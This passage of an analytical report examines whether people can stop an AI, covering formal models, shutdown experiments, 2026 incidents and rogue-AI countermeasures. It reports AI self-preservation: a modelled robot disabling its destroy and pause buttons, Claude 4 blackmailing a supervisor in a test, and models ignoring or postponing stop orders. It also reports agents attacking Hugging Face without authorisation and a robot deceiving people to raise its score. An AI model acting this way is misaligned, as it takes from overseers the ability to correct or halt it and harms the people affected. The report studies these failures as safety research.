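The result also depends on how reliable the robot thinks the person is. If the person presses the right button with probability c, the commitment gives log2(2c²) bits, which is positive only when c is above about 0.71. A robot that believes people choose correctly 70 per cent of the time would score higher by doing task A without asking. An AI that underestimates people would therefore take decisions away from them, and the score would not reveal the error because it is calculated from the same underestimate.

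This problem does not arise in the 2026 paper's proof that a robot loses nothing by binding itself to its own best policy, because the proof assumes a perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes its best action.

At the waterworks with hand valves for two settings and no lock, a binding commitment by the AI to carry out every order would raise guaranteed power from 0 bits to 3. Fallback power would not change, because the commitment is useless once the AI is gone, so the dependence gap would still be 2 bits. In Heitzig and Potham's model, committing removes actions from those available to the robot. At a real waterworks, someone would have to build a mechanism to remove them, because a promise alone would leave guaranteed power at 0 bits.

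The robot also chooses what to commit to. It usually can't explain a complicated policy in full, so in the paper's example it labels a limited number of buttons, each with one policy. It would sort people's possible goals into groups and, for each group, offer the policy that serves it best. With four buttons and eight settings, the operators could count on 2 bits, but the robot would have decided which four settings to offer. The theorem also applies to policies that people would dislike. If the robot's best policy includes disabling its off switch, it does at least as well by committing to that policy.

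### The pause button and the destroy button

To compare futures, the robot needs to add up human power over time. For one person, and with the authors' setting that allows a step-by-step calculation, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = -2^{-k\,I(s)} + \gamma_r\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where γ_r is the robot's own discount factor. The constant k = ξη multiplies two of the authors' parameters, one for aversion to inequality between people (ξ) and one for aversion to unevenness over time (η). The gridworld experiment used ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, so k = 1 is close to the authors' own choice. At k = 1, a step in which the person has 3 bits costs 1/8, a step with 1 bit costs 1/2, and a step with 0 bits costs 1. Losing the last bit therefore hurts the score four times as much as falling from 3 bits to 2.

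Heitzig and Potham apply this to a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. The person has y bits of power over the rest of the world while the robot is active, and x bits while it is paused or destroyed. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can then decide whether the robot runs, and a working destroy button adds another. At each step, the robot expects the person to have it paused with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

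They conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently end its help. It will usually leave the pause button working, unless p, q or the gap d = y − x is too large.

For the pause button alone, the condition follows from the formula above. With the button disabled, the person has y bits at every step. With it enabled, they have y + 1 bits while the robot is active and x + 1 while it is paused. The robot leaves the button working if

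$$(1-\gamma_r p)\,2^{-k(y+1)} + \gamma_r p\,2^{-k(x+1)} < 2^{-ky}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma_r p < \frac{2^k - 1}{2^{kd} - 1}$$

This condition is recomputed and differs from the published one, because the paper's proof seems to mix units. The proof gives x and y in bits but writes the payoffs as powers of them, such as −y^(−k), where the formula for V gives −2^(−ky). In the 2025 version, x and y counted goals, and powers were correct, so the expressions probably weren't updated when the units changed. For y = 100, x = 90 and γ_r = 0.99, the robot enables the pause button under the published condition when p is below about 1/11. If those numbers count goals, people lose only 0.15 bits when the robot pauses. If they are bits, people lose 10, and the recomputed limit on p at k = 1 is about 1/1,000.

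The same recomputation gives limits for other gaps. In the table, k is 1 and γ_r is 0.99. The figures for the destroy button assume that nobody uses the pause button.

| Gap d, in bits | Pause button works if the chance of a pause is below | Destroy button works if the chance of destruction per step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | No limit | 1 in 600 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,400 |
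| 3 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

The paper's general conclusion still holds, but the robot stops tolerating pauses much sooner as people come to depend on it. At a gap of 5 bits, it would disable the pause button if it expected people to pause it for more than about 3 per cent of the time.

Even a robot whose help is worth nothing (d = 0) would disable the destroy button if people were likely to press it more than about once in 200 steps, because destroying the robot removes the choice of whether to run it, and that choice counts as human power in the score. The 2025 version finds the same protectiveness in a case unrelated to the robot's survival, where a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person could otherwise attain 100 goals, the robot withholds the pill unless their chance of taking it is below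 about one in a million per step.

Few people would object to a robot that keeps such pills out of reach. The destroy button is different because the robot decides whether people may get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham list refusals to be destroyed or paused among the "maybe less desirable" effects of their objective. They add that these refusals happen only when refusing raises human power as the objective measures it, so it isn't clear that the refusals are bad.

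I think this defence fails in the cases where people would want a destroy button. The model treats a press as an accident that happens with a fixed probability, whether or not anything is wrong with the robot. People would mostly press the button because they doubted that the robot was helping. Their doubt is evidence that y is lower than the robot believes, and the calculation leaves that evidence out.

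### How the objective can create dependence

Lowering x never improves the robot's score, so the robot gains nothing from people being helpless without it. But it has reason to preserve x only to the extent that it expects to be paused, destroyed or broken, and a robot that has disabled both buttons and trusts its own hardware expects none of these. The value of each step is then −2^(−ky), which does not depend on x. Such a robot would give up any amount of what people can do alone for the smallest increase in what they can do with its help.

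This can happen even to a robot that begins by accepting pauses. Suppose the waterworks has hand valves for two settings, and the operators keep an obedient robot paused on three days in ten. The robot could replace the hand valves with a motor that adds a ninth setting, which only the robot can reach. At k = 1, and ignoring the small discount, the average cost per day in each arrangement is as follows, with lower numbers better for the robot's score:

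| Arrangement | Pause button works | Pause button disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Hand valves, eight settings | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| No hand valves, nine settings | 0.189 | 0.111 |

As long as the hand valves stay, the robot does better with a working pause button. Once it can add the motor, it does best by removing the hand valves and disabling the pause button. The operators gain one setting, or 0.17 bits, while the robot runs, but they lose the pause button and everything they could do without the robot.

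The robot could also have reduced the loss from pauses by improving the hand valves. In this example, hand valves for all eight settings would cut the daily loss to 1/16, lower than under any arrangement in the table. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to teach people useful skills, and reducing this loss is one reason it might. Whether the robot improves valves, teaches people or disables a button depends on what is available and how long it takes, and disabling a button is usually quicker than training a town's residents.

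The robot can also end up with a great deal of power. The 2025 version describes a robot that opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls a separate part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands those over and goes on to the next box, because handing over switches that nobody can read would waste time. If each box holds ten switches and people can read four, after five boxes they control 20 and the robot controls 30. The paper gives research as a realistic case, since a robot might make discoveries that only it can understand.

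People's score rises with every box the robot opens, and the robot has no plan to use the extra switches against them. But each box also increases what the robot could do if its plans changed. The paper identifies one limit on this. The robot deliberately does not always take its best action, so it will sometimes flip a dangerous switch by mistake. If later boxes contain more switches that could destroy the world, the robot eventually does better to stop opening boxes.

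Some of the power people gain may also depend on false beliefs. In another 2025 example, two people each do best by cooperating if they expect the other to be selfish, and by being selfish if they expect cooperation. The robot can raise its score by leading each to expect selfishness. Both then cooperate, and each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. With accurate expectations, one would succeed for certain and the other with probability 1/3. These odds last only while the robot keeps deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs differ from its model of how others behave.

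They also suggest using the objective as a limit on an assistant that has other aims. The assistant could take an action only if the expected future was no worse than keeping human power at its present level forever. This would stop it from disempowering people to get a task done. But the present level includes the power people get from the assistant's help. If people have 3 bits of power with the assistant and 1 bit without it, and would probably use a working off switch to shut it down permanently, the limit would forbid the assistant from giving them that switch.

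### Two plans for the same town

Suppose a robot must choose between two plans for developing the waterworks. Plan A gives the operators 3 bits with the AI and 0 bits without it. Plan B gives them 2 bits either way, because they can reach four settings by hand and the AI adds no others. Let p now be the share of the future in which the AI is gone.

If the robot maximises the average number of bits, plan A is worth 3(1 − p) and plan B is worth 2, so B is better when p is above 1/3. If it minimises Heitzig and Potham's average cost with k = 1, plan A has an average cost of (1 − p)/8 + p and plan B has 1/4, so B is better when p is above 1/7. If it maximises guaranteed power, which is the number of bits in the worst case, and the set of AI behaviours includes shutting down, plan A gives 0 bits and plan B gives 2, so B is better whatever p is.

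The constant k sets how close the robot comes to the worst-case rule. For any k, B wins when

$$p > \frac{2^k - 1}{2^{3k} - 1}$$

At k = 2 this is 1/21, and it approaches zero as k grows.

The cost formula also limits how far plan A can make up for the AI's absence by offering more power while the AI works. A version of A that offers 30 bits while the AI works would beat plan B on average bits even if the AI were gone for 90 per cent of the future. But under the cost formula with k = 1, plan B wins whenever p is above 1/4, no matter how much power A offers while the AI works, because the days with 0 bits alone give A a higher cost than B's. This is a strength of Heitzig and Potham's objective over a plain average of human power.

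When d is 3, the condition for plan B is the same as the condition for disabling the pause button, because in both cases the robot can add 1 bit at the risk of a 3-bit fall. More caution leads the robot to prepare people for life without it if the risk is that it will break, but to stop people from pausing it if the risk is that they will. Raising k therefore cannot make a robot both better at avoiding dependence and more willing to be paused, unless it also narrows the gap between x and y.

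### Making the robot plan for its own failure

The main formula does not specify how likely the robot is to fail. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose two ways to account for possible failure. Both put a "wrapper" around the robot's learned model of the world, adding events the robot did not learn from experience.

One wrapper adds a rate δ at which the robot becomes defunct, either temporarily or permanently. The paper calls for δ to be above 1 − γ_r, which means a chance of failure above 1 per cent per step when γ_r is 0.99. If the failure is permanent, about half of the discounted future comes after it, so p in the comparison of the two plans is about one half. Plan B then wins on average bits and, more clearly, at k = 1, where a rate of 0.17 per cent per step would already be enough.

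The other wrapper adds a rate at which the robot becomes permanently corrupt, after which it tries to minimise human power. Unlike the first wrapper, this prepares people for an AI that works against them. At the waterworks with hand valves and no lock, a corrupt robot would undo the operators' work and pick settings at random, leaving them with −3 bits and a penalty of 8 per day when k is 1. With the lock, it could not push them below 1 bit, where the penalty is 1/2. A robot that expects it might go defunct has a reason to keep the hand valves, but only one that expects it might become corrupt also has a reason to install a lock on its own motors.

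The paper implements corruption by reversing the sign of human power. It also reverses the sign of the long-term total whenever the robot passes between its normal and corrupt states. As described, this appears to go wrong, because the long-term total falls as penalties accumulate, so reversing it turns a long corrupt future into an advantage. For constant human power and γ_r = 0.99, a recomputation gives the corrupt future only one ten-thousandth of the penalty of a normal future with the same power. The robot would then have almost no reason to prepare for corruption. Averaging over time before reversing the sign removes the problem in this case, so the idea is still viable. But neither version tests either wrapper.

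### Who sets the rate, and whether it lasts

Heitzig and Potham write of "forcing" the system to assume that it may fail, and the developer has to choose a probability of failure that the robot's experience may not support. A low number makes the robot more useful today. Customers comparing products would see the third bit that plan A offers, but not what they stood to lose until the AI was gone. A company that earns money from an indispensable AI has a reason to choose a low number.

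Even if the developer chooses a sensible failure rate, a robot that works well might abandon it as evidence accumulates. If each step is a day and γ_r is 0.99, the first wrapper requires an assumed failure rate of more than 1 per cent a day. After twenty years without a failure, any AI that learns from evidence would conclude that the assumption was false. A robot that looks about thirty years ahead can work with a more believable rate, because 1 − γ_r is then about one in 11,000 per day. At that rate, twenty years without a failure would be about as likely as not. Records from a thousand copies of the same robot would still refute that rate within a year if none of them failed.

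As long as the wrapper is part of the model the robot plans with, the robot treats its own failure as a real possibility and has no reason to remove the wrapper. The danger arises if it can compare the wrapper with what it has learned. According to the learned model, plan B slightly reduces people's power every day to guard against something that never happens, so removing the wrapper would look to the robot like a way to *increase* human power. In the same way, if the robot were confident in its own goodwill, it would drop the assumption about corruption.

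Heitzig reports that he gave such a restriction to a bot running on Claude Opus 4.6, with written instructions to increase human empowerment but "not to maximize" it. The bot frequently forgot the restriction and told people that it was trying to maximise human empowerment. He allows that better models might not do this, but he remains very sceptical that anyone can verify the safety of a system whose decision-making part is learned rather than hard-coded. The anecdote shows that asking an AI to observe a limit is not enough. It doesn't show that a robot would discard the wrapper around its planning model, which is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction in a text file.

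The second wrapper can help only through what the robot does before it becomes corrupt. After that, the robot has no reason to respect any assumption its developers gave it, but a lock it installed earlier still works. The town could also install the lock itself, and then the robot's belief about the failure rate would not matter.

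## Stopping an AI that does not cooperate

Many ways of stopping an AI depend partly on its cooperation. Telling it to stop depends on this entirely, because the AI has to obey. But people can lock its motors, or cut off its electricity or computers, without its help.

### Four ways to stop an AI

Suppose the town decides to shut down the AI at its waterworks. It might do so in any of four ways:

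1. An operator types an order to stop. The AI has to read the order, accept it as genuine and carry it out.
2. An operator presses a switch on the AI's control cabinet. The switch works without the AI's agreement, but the AI could disable it, so the AI has to leave it alone.
3. An operator presses a switch that the AI cannot reach. The AI doesn't have to do anything, provided that it runs only on the machine the switch controls.
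4. People cut the power or computing wherever the AI is running. This also stops copies on other machines, but people have to find those machines and control them.

Each method needs less from the AI than the one before it, and the last needs much more from people. The table compares the methods by people's guaranteed power over whether the AI runs, which is 1 bit if people can decide this and 0 bits if they cannot. Each column adds a behaviour to the set Π of things the AI might do.

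| Method | AI obeys | AI may also ignore orders | AI may also disable switches it can reach | AI may also run on other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch within the AI's reach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch out of the AI's reach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cutting power or computing everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, if people control every machine |

The table leaves out what an AI might do to the people who would press the switch. Keeping the switch in a locked room does not help if the person with the key is afraid to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

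### Corrigibility as a disposition

A stop order, or a switch within the AI's reach, works only if the AI is corrigible. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced this use of the word in 2015. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

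Thorstad reports that Soares and his co-authors set four requirements for a corrigible AI. It should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) attributes a more formal list of requirements, concerning a single switch, to the same researchers. These include that the AI must not try to cause the switch to be pressed, and must not influence it through other agents that the AI creates.

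The requirements to repair and preserve safety measures contribute the most to guaranteed power, though they are easy to overlook. People still depend on an AI's future obedience if all it does is obey a stop order. If it also maintains a switch that it cannot reach, they can stop it even after its disposition has changed.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that it has no other goal to weigh against accepting correction. The suggested training methods include rewarding the AI according to a formal measure of corrigibility, collecting human feedback on how well it defers to people, and attacking it in ways designed to provoke incorrigible behaviour. If these methods worked, the AI would be disposed to accept shutdown, but people would still need some reason to think it would do so in situations the training had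 not covered.

They would also need to decide whose corrections the AI should accept. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that corrigibility lets someone change an AI's goal from benefiting society to serving a few private interests.

### When a disposition is a guarantee

Guaranteed power is the least power humans would have under any AI policy in Π. An AI's disposition to accept shutdown therefore counts as a guarantee only if it justifies excluding every kind of refusal from Π, and a long record of obedience doesn't justify that.

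Rost lists three ways a superintelligent AI might be corrigible. It might value accepting limits, which in his view only restates the problem of giving an AI the right values. Its design might prevent it from getting round the limits however capable it became, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. Or it might be unable to get round them, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that the AI would accept limits because it saw that keeping people's trust helped it to govern well.

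People are guaranteed to be able to stop an AI only if its design rules out circumventing a shutdown or it lacks the ability to do so. For most AI systems so far, the guarantee has come from inability. The owner of a program that runs on one computer can unplug the computer, and the program cannot prevent it. This guarantee weakens as AI becomes more capable, even if the AI is no more inclined to resist.

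### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an AI would have its own reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot aims only to benefit a human but is unsure whether a particular action would do so. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

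Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If she knows whether the action is good, she allows it when it is and switches the robot off when it isn't. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Her decision tells the robot something it didn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human the robot never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

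The result holds only if her pressing the switch is evidence about whether the action is good. If she pressed it half the time, regardless of the action, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that a robot gains nothing by waiting if it treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment. Heitzig and Potham's robot treats people's use of its pause and destroy buttons this way.

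Real people also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She now allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. A robot that expected her to be wrong more often than that would bypass the switch because it believed that doing so was better for her.

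### Why deference ends with certainty

The limit of 0.4 is the robot's own estimate of the chance that its action is bad. That is no coincidence. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, and p is at least one half, then

$$\text{act} = 10(2p - 1) \qquad \text{wait} = 10(p - e)$$

and waiting is better when e is less than 1 − p. The robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain, with a human who errs 5 per cent of the time.

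| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waits if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | No error rate is low enough |

Because real people make mistakes, a robot that is certain what they want has a reason to bypass its off switch. It would be indifferent between acting and waiting for a person's decision only if that person never made mistakes.

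People would sometimes want a robot to bypass human control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would put an off switch within the toddler's reach, because the car knows better than the toddler what it is supposed to do. But a robot uses its own estimates to decide whether to act or wait for a human's decision. Suppose its action is good only 60 per cent of the time, but the robot puts the figure at 99 per cent. It bypasses a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, and she gets an average payoff of 2 when waiting would have given her 5.5. As a robot becomes more overconfident, people need the switch more, but the robot has less reason to respect it.

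Learning also gives a robot less reason to defer, even if it learns correctly. After watching people for twenty years, it should be less uncertain about what they value. Its designers could program it to remain uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that their robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

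*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot will do. The calculation still assumes that the robot is right about which things could matter to people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption and considers a robot whose model of human values contains an error, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus. The robot does not consider the true values possible, so more evidence does not lead it to them. It can then ignore a shutdown command while trying to do what people want.

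One response is to make deference part of what the AI values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of utility functions and claims to prove that they guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where neither player sees everything. To rely on such a proof at the waterworks, the town would need to know that its AI had those utility functions, and a developer who trains an AI on examples has no list of its utilities to check.

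Other theorems suggest why corrigibility is difficult to produce by accident. Thorstad describes a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. Thornley assumes that the agent's choices are consistent in several standard ways and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will cause a press if it prefers what would follow.

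Thorstad questions how much this proves about real agents. When he tells his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk, the dog drops it, although it had wanted to eat it. The dog's preference changes once he asks. An AI's preferences could change in the same way, or it could object to tampering with its own shutdown button. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's models do either.

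### What language models do when told to stop

Thorstad describes the best-known experiment, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began reporting in 2025. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, and each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer further problems.

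OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when they instructed the model that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

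Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, concluded that ambiguous instructions caused much of the resistance. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down, and it wasn't obvious what the second instruction required them to do. When the researchers told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to run the command for the next problem, all resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning that.

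Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that it was one task in one study, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. The last point holds only when the researchers told the models to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted nearly every time. Still, the DeepMind result counts strongly against reading the experiment as evidence of a will to survive.

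An AI that misunderstands an order to stop keeps running just as a defiant one does, so the cause matters less to someone who needs it to stop. The remedy still depends on the cause, because clearer wording can correct a misunderstanding but doesn't protect against an AI with a reason to refuse. People may also have to send the order in a hurry, without time to try several wordings.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of tasks. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and asked a model what it would do next. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming test tasks; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line test tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with AI. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten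 positions for it.

An agent that reads "stop immediately" in the middle of a job may have no way to tell whether its operator or an attacker wrote it, a problem that earlier tests had left open. To address this, Biyani and colleagues gave each genuine request a digital signature and let the model ask for a check. With this system, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

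They had earlier run the two benchmarks without signatures, so that the request arrived as plain text. For another test, they hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the agent read as part of its task. A model should ignore such a planted request, since anyone able to edit the file could have put it there. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
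|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop orders were unsigned, the models most willing to stop for their operator were also the easiest for a stranger to stop. If an AI obeys any stop order, anyone who can get a message to it can shut it down. At the waterworks, a vandal could shut down the AI by writing a stop order in a maintenance report.

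Signatures helped most models a great deal, but some kept working after a check had confirmed that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures followed a successful check, or about 180 cases in 21,000 tests. Some of these may have been mistakes. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures for which the researchers recorded a reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. Other models put off stopping so that they could finish their work. Kimi checked one scheduled shutdown, found it genuine and postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When asked to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its token budget (the amount of text it was allowed to process), it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

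In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model simply issued the next command of its task, with no refusal or postponement, so someone watching only for refusals would have missed them. The responses also depended on wording. On SWE-chat, Qwen ignored 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop now, while all the models together ignored only 0.3 per cent of notices that the task had been cancelled.

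The best models in the study almost always stopped when they could check who was asking, and none of this looks like a plan to avoid being switched off. The failure rates would still matter to someone running many agents. At 3.6 per cent, an order to stop sent to 1,000 agents would leave about 36 working. Sending the order again would help if the failures were independent, but much less if the agents that kept working still had the same reason to continue, such as a nearly finished task.

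All these experiments test whether an AI obeys. In *ShutdownMod*, the model itself has to choose the action that ends the session, but the operator of a real agent can often end its process without its cooperation. Failure rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if people used a switch, and people might still be able to stop an AI that often fails the tests.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

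Events in 2026 tested the other methods outside the laboratory. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. OpenAI described the episode in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

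OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported another pause in training that month, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

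These pauses did not require the models to agree to anything. A company that controls the computers can decline to start a training run or to release a model, whatever the model is disposed to do. This is guaranteed power, and it is evidence against the claim that people have already lost the ability to stop advanced AI.

It has two limits. The first is time, because moving a switch further from the AI's reach does not make anyone use it sooner. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack had ended, so its ability to stop them did not help Hugging Face. OpenAI could decide over a month whether the agents ran, but during the three days of the attack it did not know there was a decision to make.

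The other limit is that the power to pause training belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not pause OpenAI's training, and the public could do so only through a government or a court. OpenAI also lost time and delayed a product by pausing. A company with more to lose, or a town that could not run its water supply without the AI, might have decided not to pause.

### When an AI is running on many machines

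Cutting off an AI's computing is easiest when its developer owns the computers, and much harder if the AI has spread to other people's machines. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that most research on loss of control concerns prevention, and very little addresses what to do once an AI operates outside human control. He proposes that governments prepare for such incidents as they would for other emergencies, with plans to contain the AI and neutralise the threat, and infrastructure and institutions that reduce the damage.

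*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considers the most extreme case, in which an AI is spreading worldwide, can survive without human maintenance and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and might destroy electronics there. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Even then the effect would be uncertain, because buildings shield the equipment inside them. Metal siding without windows reduces the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may be especially well protected. Other nuclear powers might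 mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses would also damage the electrical grid and communications that people would need afterwards, so this method could destroy much of people's fallback power along with the AI.

Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not copy itself further or coordinate its copies. The United States might be able to quickly disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would fail after about a day. But this would mainly hinder people, because an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, satellites and many private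 links. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic but leave some routes open. At best, any of these measures would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from the infected machines without using the internet to organise the work.

The last option is to use other AI against it. Vermeer considers programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing resources, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find and delete it. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to find capacity wherever it could. However, a hunter independent enough to win might also be hard to control, and people would then be relying on a second AI's cooperation to stop the first.

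Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread across the world, and that prevention and plans agreed in advance matter most. His study covers what happens after easier methods have failed, so it does not show that people can't switch off an AI in general. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because they don't have global reach, but he says they would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets. People have the most power to stop an AI while it runs on a few machines they can identify.

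People also have to know which AI to stop. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response. The week OpenAI took to identify its own agents suggests that this part of the exercises was realistic.

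### The right to stop an AI and the ability to do it

A law or contract can give people the right to shut down an AI without giving them the means. Suppose the town's contract says the council may switch off the waterworks AI at any time, but the AI runs in the supplier's data centre abroad and nobody on the council knows whom to call at night. The council has a formal override, but during a single night it has 0 bits of power over whether the AI runs.

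Rost's test of corrigibility also reflects his warning that an override means little without the practical ability to use it. He argues that the ability to shut down an AI that governs people must be technically guaranteed as well as written into law. Identifiable human institutions must have the authority to shut it down, and doing so must not require abilities they lack.

Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency with full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes this to the dictator's circumstances as well as his character. The dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. Where such conditions weakened in later states, emergency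 powers tended to grow and to outlast the emergency. None of these conditions would hold for a superintelligent AI, so a time limit in its constitution would work only if the AI were willing to observe it.

For a less capable AI, practical capacity consists of a switch that the AI cannot reach, staff who know where it is and may use it without waiting for a meeting, a way to notice trouble quickly, and a record of every machine the AI runs on. A town can check most of these by switching the AI off on a quiet day without warning the supplier. If the council dare not run this test because the water supply would fail, then even with a good switch it lacks the practical capacity to stop the AI.

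## What people can still do once the AI is gone

Whether the council dares to switch off its AI depends mostly on how well the town could run its water supply the next day. So far this report has considered only the waterworks' hand valves as a fallback, but the town also needs people who know how to turn them and enough time to do it.

### What fallback power consists of

Suppose the town has installed hand valves for all eight settings. According to the engineer's drawings, its fallback power is 3 bits. But the current operators have practised only four of the settings, and the only instructions for the other four are in the AI's database, which would disappear with the AI. Two of the four practised settings need three people turning valves at once, and only two people work at night. The town therefore has 2 bits of fallback power by day and 1 bit at night.

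A shortage of equipment, skills, records or staff limits how much people can do with the others. More valves would not help this town. A printed manual and some practice would give it 3 bits by day, and a third person on the night shift would at least raise the night figure to 2 bits. A substitute system can make up for missing staff. If the town had kept the simple timer it used before the AI, the timer could switch between settings 1 and 2 with nobody at the valves.

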